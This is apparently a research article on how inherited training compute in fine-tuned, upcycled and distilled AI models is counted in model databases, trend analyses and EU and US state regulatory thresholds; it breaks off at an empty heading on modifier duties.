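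Like the earlier work on upcycling, Liew and Kato found that the longer a parent had trained, the less its child gained from additional tokens. This is weaker evidence of a difference between inherited and new compute than it seems, because returns also shrink within a single run. *ZGCM-1* (2026), on an open model for mathematics and search, reports scores for 54 checkpoints from one run of 4.19 trillion tokens. The model made 92% of its total gain on MMLU, a test of general knowledge, in the first 2.5 trillion tokens, and the remaining 8% in the last 40% of the run. Even if old and new tokens were interchangeable, a trillion more would improve a model that had already seen ten trillion less than one that had seen one trillion.

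Better evidence would be a case where two checkpoints get the same further training and the one with less earlier training becomes the better model. Springer and colleagues found this for fine-tuning. Liew and Kato's fitted formula predicts it when the further training is very long, but their measurements at that length were too noisy to confirm it.

Hernandez's effective data can also be used to make an estimate, but it is measured in characters of text rather than compute. *An Empirical Study of Scaling Laws for Transfer* (2024) gives a formula that predicts loss from the number of pretraining steps and the amount of fine-tuning data. With such a formula, a developer could estimate a descendant's loss before training it, then use the curve for models trained from scratch to find how much compute they would need to reach the same loss.

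### Above or below lineage compute

A model's from-scratch equivalent also depends on the methods allowed in the hypothetical fresh run, and it falls if those methods are better than the ones the original developers had. OpenAI Five's figure is below 1.3e22 FLOP with the settings of 2019 and would surely be higher with those of mid-2018. The figure can therefore fall over time even if the model's weights don't change.

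The size of the fresh model also matters. A larger model trained on less text could probably match Qwen3-8B with less compute than Qwen3-8B took. Qwen3-8B's from-scratch equivalent would then be lower than its own training compute, even with no parent involved. To isolate the effect of inheritance, the fresh model should be the same size as the descendant.

Training from scratch on better-chosen text may take less compute than the whole lineage used, but if such text is scarce, the new model may never catch up. In experiments by Hernandez and colleagues, models trained from scratch on a small amount of Python stopped improving as they got larger, while pretrained models kept improving. No amount of compute would have closed the gap, so the from-scratch equivalent has no finite value under those conditions.

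Matching a model can also take more compute than its lineage used for less extreme reasons. Nakamura and colleagues' longer-trained dense model used more compute than their upcycled model's whole lineage and still scored lower. Matching the upcycled model with a dense model of its parent's size would therefore have taken more compute than that lineage.

### The case for the plain sum

Any single discount on inherited compute would be wrong for most models. An inherited FLOP was worth about 0.006 new FLOPs in the Python example, close to 1 in the update by Ibrahim and colleagues, and less than zero for the smallest of Hernandez's models. The rate can even change after the parent's training has ended, as the work on fine-tuning methods shows. Measuring the right discount for a given model would require a series of new training runs.

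The plain sum needs no benchmark or hypothetical run, and two people with the same training records should get the same total. It also sets an upper limit on how much earlier training helped shape a model's inherited weights. If the runs behind those weights took 5e23 FLOP, no more than that can have helped, however much of it was wasted. The sum doesn't limit performance, since the from-scratch equivalent can be higher. It also leaves out what developers learned from other runs, as with Rerun.

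Ranking models by the plain sum can still mislead. OpenAI Five has five times the lineage compute of the system that beat it in more than 98% of their games. Publishing inherited and added compute separately would at least let readers see how much of a total comes from older training and judge how far to trust it.

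## How do model databases record inherited compute?

Epoch AI's database of AI models can record both inherited and added compute. Each model has its own row, with columns for training compute, the base model's name and fine-tuning compute. Epoch AI added the last two columns in November 2023, according to the edit history of its *Epoch Database Guide*. A user can in principle subtract one figure from another to separate inherited compute from added compute, but the rule for filling the columns is ambiguous and most of the fields are empty.

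### The written rule

Epoch AI counts a model's pretraining and any "pretrained base models used as components" toward its training compute. It records fine-tuning compute in a separate column. Training counts as fine-tuning if the developers call it that, or if they unambiguously used a pretrained model in a distinct phase of training.

The training-compute column seems to include the fine-tuning as well. Epoch AI's *Records*, the guide to the columns, defines training compute as the total, "i.e. pretrain + finetune", and the older guide uses the same phrase. On that definition, the training-compute column holds the whole lineage compute, and the fine-tuning column repeats part of it. The hypothetical assistant with a lineage compute of 1.25e24 FLOP would then have 1.25e24 in the training-compute column and 5e22 in the fine-tuning column. Adding them as if they were separate amounts would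 give 1.30e24, which is 4% too much.

Continued pretraining is hard to classify under this rule. Moonshot describes the 15.7 trillion tokens of training that turned Kimi K2 into K2.5 as pretraining, but the rule counts any distinct phase of training on a pretrained model as fine-tuning. The same problem arises with upcycling. Nakamura and colleagues took a finished dense model and trained it further as a mixture-of-experts model, which is fine-tuning under the rule, although few people would use that term for training on 500 billion tokens of general text.

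The label affects only the breakdown if the main column includes all compute, but it can change the total several times over if the column leaves out fine-tuning. The effect is largest for models with more added than inherited compute, and Composer 2 appears to be one. Lee Robinson, a vice president at its developer, Cursor, said that roughly a quarter of its training compute came from the Kimi base, according to Particle.news' *Cursor Confirms Composer 2 Built on Moonshot’s Kimi K2.5 After Community Discovery*. If that quarter is K2.5's lineage compute of 5.9e24 FLOP, Cursor added about 1.8e25 FLOP, for a total of about 2.4e25. The next version, Composer 2.5, started from the same K2.5 checkpoint, and Cursor's own share was 85%, according to Handy AI's *Model Drop* (2026). By the same arithmetic, its total is about 3.9e25 FLOP.

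| Model | Main column with all training included (FLOP) | Main column if later training is left out (FLOP) |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V3.1 | 3.5e24 | 3.3e24 |
| Kimi K2.5 | 5.9e24 | 2.9e24 |
| Composer 2 | 2.4e25 | 5.9e24 |
| Composer 2.5 | 3.9e25 | 5.9e24 |

These figures come from token counts and company statements, not from Epoch's entries, and the two for Cursor are rough. Robinson may have counted only the training that turned K2 into K2.5, about 3.0e24 FLOP. In that case, Cursor would have added about 9e24 FLOP, and Composer 2's total, including K2's original training, would be about 1.5e25. He may also have meant chip time rather than FLOP. Chips usually run less efficiently during reinforcement learning, so Cursor's share of the FLOP would be smaller than its share of the time.

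In *A technical report on Composer 2*, Rush divides Cursor's work into continued pretraining and reinforcement learning. A database could reasonably put the continued pretraining in the main column and the reinforcement learning in the other, which would give a third figure between the two in the table.

The base-model column accepts only one name. This is enough for a chain of models, because a reader can look up the parent's row, then the grandparent's, and so on. But the column can't record both parents of a merged model such as R1T Chimera.

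For a model fine-tuned from a published one, Epoch's compute column covers the whole lineage, but its training-time column leaves out the hours spent on the base model. Dividing compute by training time would therefore give a hardware speed 25 times too high for the hypothetical assistant. When Epoch estimates compute by multiplying the number of chips by their speed and the reported hours, the result covers only the fine-tuning, so the base model's compute must be added separately.

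### What the entries contain

*Records* also shows how many of the database's 3,731 models have each field filled in.

| Field | Models with an entry | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Training compute | 1,429 | 38% |
| Base model | 709 | 19% |
| Fine-tuning compute | 260 | 7% |

At least 449 models therefore have a named base model but no figure for fine-tuning compute, even if all 260 figures belong to models with a named base. A blank may mean that the developer did no fine-tuning, that the amount is unknown, or that nobody has looked. For most derived models, the database can't be used to separate added from inherited compute.

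Some copies of the data have more detail. DataHub, a site that republishes public datasets, lists the columns in Epoch's files as of March 2026. The file of frontier models has columns for the base model's compute and for the total of base and fine-tuning compute, neither of which is a field in *Records*. It also has a column for the compute used to generate synthetic data or to run a teacher model in distillation. If all three were filled in, users would not have to guess what the total includes.

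NVIDIA trained Nemotron-4 340B on 8 trillion tokens and then on another trillion. In *Compute-intensive models*, a public table from the same database, Epoch calculates compute from all 9 trillion tokens and records 1.8e25 FLOP in one row, with no base model and no fine-tuning compute. The last trillion tokens took about 2.0e24 FLOP. DeepSeek made V3.1 by training V3 on a similar number of additional tokens, 839 billion, but it had already released V3. Whether additional training is included in an existing total or produces a new model with a parent can therefore depend on whether the developer had already released the model before that training.

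For closed models, the base-model field depends on what the company has disclosed. GPT-4o's row has a note that it is definitely a new model and not a fine-tune of GPT-4, and includes OpenAI's statement that it trained a single new model on text, images and sound. GPT-4 Turbo's row has no such note and lists no base model. Its compute estimate of 2.2e25 FLOP comes from benchmark scores and is almost the same as GPT-4's 2.1e25. The two models could come from separate runs of similar size, or one could have inherited most of its training from the other.

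Compute totals don't help determine whether one model was built from another, as two of Anthropic's models show. Claude 3.7 Sonnet's estimate is 3.35e25 FLOP, slightly less than the 3.65e25 for the earlier Claude 3.5 Sonnet. If Anthropic had built the later model on the earlier one's final weights, its lineage compute could not be lower. But both estimates are too uncertain for an 8% gap to be evidence about the models' relationship. The estimate for 3.7 rests on remarks about its cost, and Epoch AI puts the range at 1.1e25 to 1.0e26. The estimate for 3.5 comes from benchmark scores, a method that was off by a factor of 2.2 on average when Epoch tested it on models with known compute.

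### The largest training run

In September 2026, Epoch AI still named xAI's Grok 4 as the largest known training run, at about 5e26 FLOP. *Compute-intensive models* estimates 4.64e26 FLOP for Grok 3, based on how long it trained on a cluster of 100,000 chips and on xAI's comparisons with Grok 2.

By lineage compute, Grok 4 is slightly ahead. By added compute, the answer depends on how much it inherited. If xAI trained it from random weights, it also holds that record. If it started from Grok 3's final weights, its added compute was only about 4e25 FLOP, less than a tenth of Grok 3's. More generally, Grok 4 holds the record for added compute only if it inherited less than about 4e25 FLOP. (All of this takes the two estimates at face value. Epoch's highest confidence grade allows for an error of a factor of three, so even the order of the two models by lineage compute is uncertain.)

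A figure for a model's total compute may cover several runs, perhaps months apart and on different hardware. The word "run" makes this easy to miss. Someone who wants to know how large a cluster a company can operate needs the compute added during the longest stage, not the total.

### Total compute spent

Adding up the totals of related models counts their shared training more than once. DeepSeek reports that it made V3.1 from V3 with two phases of training on long passages. It then trained V3.1 further to make V3.2, which added about 2.1e23 FLOP by the formula.

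| Model | Added compute (FLOP) | Lineage compute (FLOP) |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V3 | 3.3e24 | 3.3e24 |
| DeepSeek-V3.1 | 1.9e23 | 3.5e24 |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 2.1e23 | 3.7e24 |
| Sum | 3.7e24 | 10.4e24 |

DeepSeek used about 3.7e24 FLOP to pretrain all three. The sum of the lineage totals is 2.8 times as much, because it includes V3's original run three times and V3.1's continuation twice. A fourth release with a small update would add about another 3.7e24 FLOP to the sum, even though the update itself would use little compute. Comparing companies by such sums would mostly measure how often each one releases a new version.

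Denain and Wu avoid double counting in their study of what AI companies spend on final training runs. When a company released both a base model and a fine-tuned version, they counted the base model's compute once. They estimate that final runs used 22.6% of MiniMax's research compute and 12.3% of Z.ai's. If Z.ai had released every model in both forms and MiniMax had released only fine-tuned versions, counting each base twice would have nearly doubled Z.ai's share, to almost 25%, and put it above MiniMax's solely because of what the companies chose to release.

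### Trend lines

Analysts often plot training compute against release date and fit a line to the largest models. Derived models distort this line because they are plotted at their own release dates, although most of their compute was used earlier to train the checkpoints they were built from.

Suppose the largest model of one year took 1e24 FLOP and the largest of the next year took 4e24. Three companies also release light fine-tunes of the older model in the second year, and the database records about 1e24 FLOP for each. Trend lines are normally fitted on a logarithmic scale, where the second year's four models average 1.4e24, so compute would appear to grow 1.4 times a year instead of 4. Fine-tunes can also make the trend line too steep, if many of them are built from the newest and largest model just before the data ends.

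When Epoch AI compared Chinese language models with those from the rest of the world, it excluded models that someone had fine-tuned separately from another model, such as Med-PaLM, a medical version of Google's PaLM. It started with 2,361 models, as of January 2025, and dropped those without a publication date or a figure for training compute, which left 2,233. After removing the fine-tuned models, it kept those that ranked in their region's top ten for training compute when they came out, then dropped any that were not language or multimodal models. This left 49 Chinese models and 60 others. Since late 2021, training compute had grown 2.9-fold a year among the Chinese models and 4.8-fold among the others.

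The filter is especially important in comparisons between countries, because developers in one country can fine-tune open-weight models from another. Epoch labelled a model as Chinese if at least one of its developers had its headquarters in China. Without the filter, a light Chinese fine-tune of Meta's Llama 3.1-405B would have topped the Chinese list with 3.8e25 FLOP, even though almost all of its training took place in the United States. The largest Chinese model in Epoch's list of models above 1e25 FLOP is GLM-4-Plus, at an estimated 3.6e25 FLOP.

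The filter also removes added compute. For Med-PaLM this probably matters little. Composer 2, however, is an American model built on a Chinese base. If Robinson's figure of a quarter for the inherited share is right, dropping the model as a derivative would remove about 1.8e25 FLOP of training by an American company, three times what it inherited. Replacing lineage compute with added compute would keep that training in the data and assign it to the right country, but the fine-tuning column has too few entries for this. Epoch checked how much its growth rates depended on using ten models per region. Using only the largest model in each region changed them to 3.1 and 4.2. Epoch gives no such check with the fine-tuned models included, so the size of their effect is unknown.

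Derived models also affect Epoch's standard subsets. Epoch AI classes any model above 1e23 FLOP as large-scale. Qwen3-8B took about 1.7e24 FLOP, so by lineage compute every fine-tune of it qualifies, however little compute the fine-tuning used. The frontier subset holds the models with the most training compute at the time of their release. Epoch's main data page sets the cutoff at the top ten, and *Records* sets it at the top five. Under the top-five cutoff, five fine-tunes of the largest model would be enough to exclude a slightly smaller model trained from scratch.

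### Counting models above a threshold

The number of models above a given amount of compute matters most to regulators. It is also the statistic most sensitive to derivative models, because once a base model exceeds 1e25 FLOP, every model built on it does too.

Epoch's published list of models above that level, which dates from about mid-2025, has 33 entries. It does not count separate releases built on the same model, so Llama 3.1-405B appears once despite its many variants. Another 22 models might be above the threshold, but Epoch could not confirm this. Compute estimates for ordinary training runs are therefore already very uncertain, even before derivatives are considered.

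The list may not apply its rule consistently, and readers can't check whether it does. OpenAI's reasoning models o1 and o3 each have a row, although Epoch describes them as likely built on a frontier model at least as capable as GPT-4o. If that model was GPT-4o, which has its own row, the list counts one training run three times and should have 31 entries. If o1 and o3 share a base that OpenAI never released, they should share one row. Two rows are right only if each was built on a different large base model that isn't already in the list. Epoch thinks Gemini 2.5 Pro was also built on a frontier model, so it raises a similar question.

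Epoch AI's *How many AI models will exceed compute thresholds?* (2025) counts notable models that involve a distinct training run above a given compute threshold, and does not count further training of the same model separately. It therefore treats DeepSeek-V3 and the reasoning model R1, which DeepSeek made from V3, as one model. Epoch chose this rule partly because variants are numerous and hard to track. It concedes that some variants may be significant in their own right and that some policy frameworks may count each one.

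Under this rule, the median forecast is about 30 models above 1e26 FLOP by the start of 2027 and 235 by 2030. The 2030 forecast falls to 61 if investment stalls and rises to 528 if it booms. These scenarios assume that the largest cluster of chips costs anywhere from $30 billion to $1 trillion. But if each of the 235 base models had two derivatives, and a regulator counted those too, the median would rise to 705, well above the forecast for a boom.

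Counting only distinct large runs can also miss a model. The original training of K2 took 2.9e24 FLOP. On the lower estimate for Composer 2, Moonshot's last stage took another 3.0e24 and Cursor added 9e24. Each of these is below 1e25, but together they come to about 1.5e25. Leaving out Llama's variants is harmless because their base model is already on the list, but K2.5 would not be on the list to represent Composer 2.

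## Which inherited compute counts towards legal thresholds?

The EU imposes extra duties on developers whose models exceed 1e25 FLOP of training compute, and California, New York and Illinois do so above 1e26 operations. Pistillo and Villalobos (2025) argue in *Defending Compute Thresholds Against Legal Loopholes* that such thresholds must cover the reuse of earlier models, because a developer could otherwise build a powerful model in steps that each stay below the limit. All four jurisdictions count inherited compute when a developer extends its own model. The state laws are less clear about compute inherited through another company's weights, and none of the four counts the compute used to train a model that contributed only its outputs.

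### What the EU counts

The EU's AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model poses systemic risk if its cumulative training compute exceeds 1e25 FLOP. The developer must then evaluate the model, assess and reduce its risks, report serious incidents and keep it secure.

The Act gives little detail on what "cumulative" covers. An annex to the European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025) provides more. As a general rule, developers should count all compute that contributed to the model's capabilities. If they merge existing weights or start training from them, the compute that produced those weights counts too. This total is close to lineage compute. The annex makes no exception for weights that anyone can download, whose compute the Frontier Model Forum and Casper and colleagues would exclude.

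This rule could decide the status of Composer 2, if that model qualifies as general-purpose. On the lower of the earlier estimates, its total is about 1.5e25 FLOP, which is above the threshold only because it includes compute inherited from Kimi K2.5. A separate test determines whether Cursor is responsible for that total, by comparing the compute Cursor added with a third of the original model's compute.

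The annex goes beyond weights, as the next table shows.

| Compute used for | Counts towards 1e25? |
|---|---|
| Training the weights that a model starts from or merges | Yes |
| Further training of the model itself | Yes |
| Generating private synthetic data, including discarded samples | Yes |
| Generating synthetic data that is publicly accessible | No |
| Training a teacher model for distillation | No |
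| Training reward models and other auxiliary models | No |
| Evaluations that don't improve the model | No |
| Experiments that only taught the researchers something | No |
| Repeating calculations to save memory | No |

If a developer generates 100 samples and trains on the best ten, the compute used to generate all 100 counts, because the developer needed all of them to find the best ten. Failed experiments don't count if the developer discards their results. OpenAI Five's training wouldn't count towards Rerun either, because the team carried over only the lessons it had learned.

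The guidelines are not binding, and only the EU's Court of Justice can interpret the Act authoritatively. But the European Commission bases its enforcement on them, and it has had the power to fine developers of general-purpose models since 2 August 2026. The threshold may also change. In its online answers about the guidelines, the Commission says it must adjust the threshold when technological developments make that necessary.

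### Copied weights and copied outputs

A developer can pass on a model's abilities by copying its weights or by training another model on its outputs. Under the annex, the earlier model's training counts only when the weights are copied. Casper and colleagues describe the Commission's draft as also counting the training of models whose outputs were used, so the Commission seems to have changed its position, though the final text gives no reason for the change.

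Practicality is a likely reason. Copied weights come from a particular set of training runs, which a developer can at least try to list. A teacher's compute is often unknown, especially if the developer only pays to use the teacher through another company's servers. The web also contains a lot of text written by language models, so almost any new model has learned from several teachers. The Commission does give a practical reason for leaving out public synthetic data, which is that it may be indistinguishable from other public data.

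A model that starts from an exact copy of its parent's weights has the parent's abilities before any new training, while a student trained on text from a teacher model has to learn them, and the compute for that learning is in the student's own total. If the training text is private, the compute the teacher used to write it also counts. These amounts can still be tiny compared with the compute used to train the teacher.

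Suppose a company has a dense model with 100 billion parameters, trained on 50 trillion tokens with 3.0e25 FLOP, and wants a version with 20 billion parameters. It could prune the large model and train the result on 2 trillion tokens. That training takes 2.4e23 FLOP, which brings the smaller model's total to about 3.0e25, three times the threshold. Or it could generate 2 trillion tokens with the large model and train a new 20-billion-parameter model on them. Generating the text takes 4e23 FLOP and training on it takes 2.4e23, for a total of 6.4e23. The first total is about 47 times the second, though the two models might be similarly capable. If the company made the text public, the 4e23 FLOP would not count either.

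Casper and colleagues call this the distillation loophole. Their example is DeepSeek-V3, whose developers trained it partly on the outputs of R1, a stronger reasoning model. V3's widely quoted $6 million budget leaves out the cost of training R1. Counting R1's compute might add less than expected, because the released R1 started from V3's base weights. If the version that produced V3's training data did too, V3's total already includes most of that version's compute, and only its later training would be added.

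The Commission can partly close the loophole by designating a model as a systemic risk even if its compute is below the threshold. It must first find that the model's capabilities or impact match those of the most advanced models. This requires evidence about the finished model, whereas a developer can estimate compute before training starts.

Many developers prune a model and then train it to imitate the original, so both rules are relevant. The annex leaves out the compute used to train a distillation parent, even where the parent and the new model are the same model. The 3.8e25 FLOP that Llama-3.1-Nemotron-Ultra-253B inherited probably still counts, even if NVIDIA also used the original Llama as its teacher, because the annex specifically includes any compute that directly updated the model's parameters, and the Llama run updated every weight NVIDIA kept. If NVIDIA did use Llama as the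 teacher, though, a literal reading of the distillation exclusion could exempt that compute.

### Later versions of the same model

The annex determines a model's total compute, but a regulator also has to know where one model ends and the next begins. The Commission's guidelines define a model's lifecycle broadly, starting with the large pretraining run. Everything the same provider later does to the model, before or after release, belongs to the same model. The Commission chose this approach because developers repeatedly merge, distil and compress models, which makes it hard to draw a line between versions.

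Under the EU's approach, DeepSeek-V3, V3.1 and V3.2 count as one model, with about 3.7e24 FLOP in total. A different company made Composer 2, so it isn't part of Kimi K2's lifecycle. Epoch AI counts models similarly, treating V3 and R1 as one, so its forecasts of how many models will exceed a threshold fit the EU's approach better than a count of every release would.

A model can cross the threshold long after its release. Developers have to estimate its total compute before the large pretraining run begins. If the estimate is below 1e25 FLOP, they must keep tracking compute for the rest of the model's lifecycle, and notify the Commission within two weeks of crossing the threshold or learning that they will. A company that releases a model trained with 9e24 FLOP and extends it a year later with 2e24 FLOP would have to notify the Commission, because the total is 1.1e25 FLOP.

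The lifecycle rule is less helpful when several models share a base. Suppose a developer trains a base model with 8.5e24 FLOP and makes three specialists from it, using 8e23 FLOP for each. Each specialist has a lineage compute of 9.3e24 FLOP, but all the training together comes to 1.09e25. The guidelines don't settle which figure applies. If the base and its specialists are one model, the larger figure arguably does. The annex suggests the smaller one, since it counts compute that contributed to a model's capabilities, and training one specialist did nothing for the others.

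A very large refresh could count as a new model rather than a version of the old one. The guidelines define the large pretraining run as the foundational run that builds a model's general capabilities, and training K2 on a second 15 trillion tokens to make K2.5 could fit that description. K2.5's total would be 5.9e24 FLOP either way, because the annex counts the compute used to train the weights K2.5 started from. But if K2.5 is a new model, Moonshot would have to document two models instead of one.

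### Estimates, exceptions and smaller models

Developers may use any estimation method they believe is accurate within 30% of the figure they report. A company could thus report 8.0e24 FLOP in good faith when the true figure was 1.04e25, which is above the threshold. Under the guidelines, developers should also record their method, assumptions and uncertainty.

Inherited compute makes the 30% margin hard to meet. Suppose a developer knows it added 2e24 FLOP, but has only a third-party estimate of 7e24 FLOP for the base model. If that estimate could be wrong by a factor of three, which is the range for Epoch AI's highest confidence grade, the total could be anywhere from 4.3e24 to 2.3e25 FLOP. The developer needs the base model's parameter and token counts to narrow that range much further.

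Exceeding 1e25 FLOP creates only a presumption, which the developer can try to rebut by proving that its model is not among the most advanced, for instance with benchmark results. The burden of proof is on the developer, and the Commission will also consider how far the total exceeds the threshold. The developer of a model that inherited a lot of wasted training, as OpenAI Five did, might avoid the obligations this way. Safeguards don't help, since the Commission treats them as a way to manage systemic risk and not as evidence that there was none.

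For models without systemic risk, the guidelines use a narrower definition of training compute, which covers only the compute that directly contributed to updating the model's parameters. This definition applies to the lower threshold of 1e23 FLOP, above which the Commission normally regards a model that can generate language as general-purpose. If a developer uses 8e22 FLOP to generate private training text and 5e22 to train on it, the cumulative total is 1.3e23, but only the 5e22 counts towards the lower threshold.

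The annex gives its rule on copied weights only for the cumulative total. The narrower definition probably includes inherited compute too, because the earlier run updated parameters that the model still uses. When the same provider did both runs, the lifecycle rule leads to the same result.

### Three American states

California's SB 53, enacted in September 2025, applies to "frontier models", which are broadly trained, adaptable models whose training took more than 1e26 integer or floating-point operations. According to the codified text on the legal database Counsel Stack, the count includes the original training run and any later fine-tuning, reinforcement learning or other material modifications that "the developer applies to a preceding foundation model".

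Whether inherited compute counts matters for Grok 4. If xAI built it from Grok 3's final weights, the roughly 4e25 FLOP xAI added would alone be less than half of California's threshold. With the original run included, Grok 4 has about 5e26 FLOP and is a frontier model whether xAI started from Grok 3 or from random weights.

The wording is harder to apply when another company trained the base. "The original training run" could mean the base model's run, whoever carried it out, or only a run by the developer in question. The first reading seems more natural, because the text attaches the words "the developer" to the modifications and not to the original run. (Who counts as a frontier developer is a separate definition, based on the compute that a person has used or intends to use.)

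Even on that reading, the count can omit compute when three companies train a model in turn. Suppose the first trains a base model with 9e25 FLOP, the second adds 1.5e25 and the third adds 5e24. The second company's model has 1.05e26 FLOP and is a frontier model. For the third company's model, the law read literally counts only the original run and the changes made by "the developer", which total 9.5e25. This leaves out the second company's compute, so a fine-tune of a frontier model falls below the threshold. A regulator would probably resist this reading and treat all the compute used to make the preceding model as its original training, which gives 1.1e26.

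SB 53's definition is also less detailed than the EU's rules. It has no rule for synthetic data, teacher models or repeated calculations, and no margin of error. Merging models might count as a material modification, but the text refers to a single preceding model, and a merged model has several. The compute used to train a teacher model does not appear to count, because that training is neither the student's original run nor a change to a preceding model.

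California covers later versions through a reporting requirement rather than a lifecycle rule. Developers must publish a report before they release a new frontier model or a "substantially modified version" of an existing one, according to AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), a copy of the act in a database of AI laws. Large developers, with annual revenue above $500 million, must explain in their safety frameworks how they decide when a modification is substantial. A lightly fine-tuned frontier model stays above 1e26 operations but may not require a new report.

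By 1 January 2027, and every year after that, California's Department of Technology must recommend whether to update the definitions. It has to consider whether developers can tell in advance that the law will apply to them, how simple the test is, and whether outsiders can verify the result. Inherited compute makes all three harder to achieve if the base model's developer hasn't published its training details.

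New York once had a broader rule. The original RAISE Act covered models trained with more than 1e26 operations at a compute cost of over $100 million. The earlier State Senate text also covered any model distilled from such a model, if the distilled model's own compute cost more than $5 million. The governor signed the act in December 2025 and an amendment in March 2026, according to *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*. According to Cooley's *New York’s Frontier AI Law Gets a California Makeover* (2026), the amendment removed both the distillation rule and the cost threshold.

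The New York State Senate's *Section 1420 Definitions* (2026), which takes effect on 1 January 2027, now uses the same counting rule as California. A student model trained from random weights with 2e25 FLOP on a frontier model's outputs would fall below the threshold. New York's original act would have covered it if the two models had met the cost conditions.

New York may be able to clear up some of the ambiguity sooner than California. The Future of Privacy Forum's *SB 53 RAISE Act Comparison Chart* (2026) notes that New York's regulators can make rules directly, while California relies on recommendations to its legislature.

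Illinois adopted the same counting rule in SB 315, the *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*. The governor signed it on 6 July 2026, and it takes effect on 1 January 2027, with many of the duties starting in 2028, according to Greenberg Traurig's *Illinois Enacts Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*. An earlier amendment had a passage on who was responsible for derivative models made by unaffiliated people, but the definitions in the final act don't include it.

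### One chain under each law

Suppose a developer trains a base model with 9e25 FLOP and later continues pretraining it with another 2e25 FLOP. The last row of the table shows what would happen if a law with the states' threshold counted only the added compute.

| Rule | Base model | Extended model |
|---|---|---|
| EU (1e25) | 9e25, above | 1.1e26, above |
| California (1e26) | 9e25, below | 1.1e26, above |
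| New York (1e26) | 9e25, below | 1.1e26, above |
| Illinois (1e26) | 9e25, below | 1.1e26, above |
| Added compute only (1e26) | 9e25, below | 2e25, below |

In the EU, the extension changes little. The developer would have had to notify the Commission before the base run finished, as soon as its plans showed that total training compute would exceed 1e25 FLOP. The extended version is the same model with a higher total, and the developer has to update its documentation and continue to manage the risks.

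In the three states, the extension turns an ordinary model into a frontier model, even though the developer did more than 80% of the training earlier. This happens only because the states count inherited compute. For a chain a tenth of the size, the EU rule determines the outcome, because the extension raises the total from 9e24, which is below the EU's threshold, to 1.1e25, which is above it.

### Proposals for a wider count

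Casper and colleagues would start by counting the compute used across the developer's whole project. In the example, they would add the compute for private data, teacher models, repeated calculations and abandoned branches to the 1.1e26 FLOP. They would subtract compute used only to reduce risks to society, such as training a model to refuse criminal requests, so that developers have no reason to skimp on this work. They admit it can be hard to tell whether such work also made the model more capable, and would require developers to justify each exemption in a form that others can audit.

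Their exemption for open resources could make the total much smaller. If the developer had released the 9e25 base openly, it might later be able to report only the 2e25 plus its other compute. Their exception for a developer's own recent releases would only delay this. Their example of a recent release is one from the six months before the new project, so a developer could wait seven months. The EU annex and the state laws avoid the problem because they have no exemption for open weights.

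The paper also treats companies in a formal partnership as one developer. Otherwise, one partner could publish a half-trained checkpoint for the other to finish, and neither would have to report the full training compute. Companies with no agreement between them would still count separately.

Casper and colleagues want separate thresholds for cost and compute, so that exceeding either would bring a model under the law. New York's original act required models in its main category to exceed both, so removing the cost condition could only add models to that category.

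They leave open what to do about two models that differ only by a little fine-tuning. Such models usually behave alike, so making a developer repeat every test for each of them may be wasteful. They mention regulating developers or model families as one option. The EU's lifecycle rule already does something similar for versions by the same provider.

A still wider proposal, part of a plan for international limits on training, would add up all the computation in a model's causal history back to September 2021. This would include its base models, any models that might have written some of its training data, and the causal histories of all those models. Developers could stop tracing when they reached random weights or data that provably existed before that date. The proposal would also weight operations by numerical precision, counting a 16-bit multiplication 1.2 times as much as an 8-bit one,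 whereas the Commission counts them equally.

This would close the distillation loophole, but it would make the totals of very different models look alike. GPT-4 took about 2.1e25 FLOP to train by Epoch AI's estimate, and text it wrote is now across the web. A university team that trained a small model on recent web pages with 1e22 FLOP would probably have to add GPT-4's training compute, which would bring the model's total to about twice the EU's threshold. Nearly every other model trained on such pages would also have a total of at least 2.1e25 FLOP. To avoid counting GPT-4's compute, the team would have to filter out all text that a language model might have written, which nobody can do reliably, or give up everything published in the past five years.

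## When does a fine-tuner's added compute make it responsible for the model?

Counting inherited compute can put a model above a threshold without settling who is responsible for it. In the opening example, a company used 5e22 FLOP to fine-tune an assistant from weights that had already taken 1.2e24 FLOP to train. Lawmakers have to decide when such a company legally becomes the model's developer, and they mostly look at how much compute it added. The EU compares the added compute with the original model's training compute, while California compares it with a fixed amount.

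### The one-third test

The AI Act places its duties on a model's "provider". It acknowledges that fine-tuning can turn one model into another, but doesn't specify when the person doing the fine-tuning becomes a provider. According to the guidelines of the European Commission, this happens only if the change significantly alters the model's generality, capabilities or systemic risk. The Commission uses compute as an indication of such a change:

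added compute > ⅓ × training compute of the original model

The assistant's 5e22 FLOP is about 4% of 1.2e24 FLOP, so its maker would not become a provider. A company that adds more than a third of the original model's compute supplies more than a quarter of the finished model's lineage compute.

The test applies to downstream modifiers, who are independent of the original provider and don't act on its behalf. It can be unclear who the modifier is when a customer fine-tunes a model on the original provider's servers. The Commission considers control over the weights an important factor. A customer who only uploads examples may therefore not be the modifier, and the training would then count as the original provider's own work.

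The Commission chose a relative test so that it treats large and small models alike. Training on a given amount of text takes more compute with a larger model, so a fixed limit would allow less modification of large models than of small ones. If N is the number of active parameters, D the number of original training tokens and d the number of new ones, the test becomes

6 × N × d > ⅓ × 6 × N × D, or d > D/3

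Whatever the model's size, a modifier can train it on up to a third as many tokens as its original training used without becoming a provider. For Qwen3-8B, which was trained on 36 trillion tokens, the limit is 12 trillion. For a model of the same size trained on 1 trillion tokens, it is 333 billion. Perhaps the limit should fall as original training gets longer, because Springer and colleagues found that the longer a model has trained, the more a given change to its weights damages what it knows.

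If a modifier can neither find out nor estimate the original model's training compute, the Commission replaces the test with a fixed limit of a third of 1e25 FLOP if the original model has systemic risk, or a third of 1e23 FLOP if it does not.

| Original model's compute (FLOP) | Limit if known | Limit if unknown |
|---|---|---|
| 5e23, no systemic risk | 1.7e23 | 3.3e22 |
| 5.9e24, no systemic risk | 2.0e24 | 3.3e22 |
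| 3.8e25, systemic risk | 1.3e25 | 3.3e24 |

The fixed limit is usually much stricter. Kimi K2.5 has a lineage compute of about 5.9e24 FLOP and 32 billion active parameters. A modifier who knows this can train it on about 10 trillion more tokens, but one who can't estimate it reaches the limit after about 170 billion. Modifiers therefore have a good reason to make an estimate, and a developer that keeps its token counts secret makes life harder for anyone who builds on its model. (The fixed limit is more generous only in unusual cases, such as a model that the Commission has designated as a systemic risk although its compute is well below 1e25.)

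The European Commission thought few modifications would meet the test when it published the guidelines in July 2025, and it described the test as mainly forward-looking. On its web page about the guidelines, the Commission still says that modifiers become providers only in exceptional circumstances.

### What the modifier has to do

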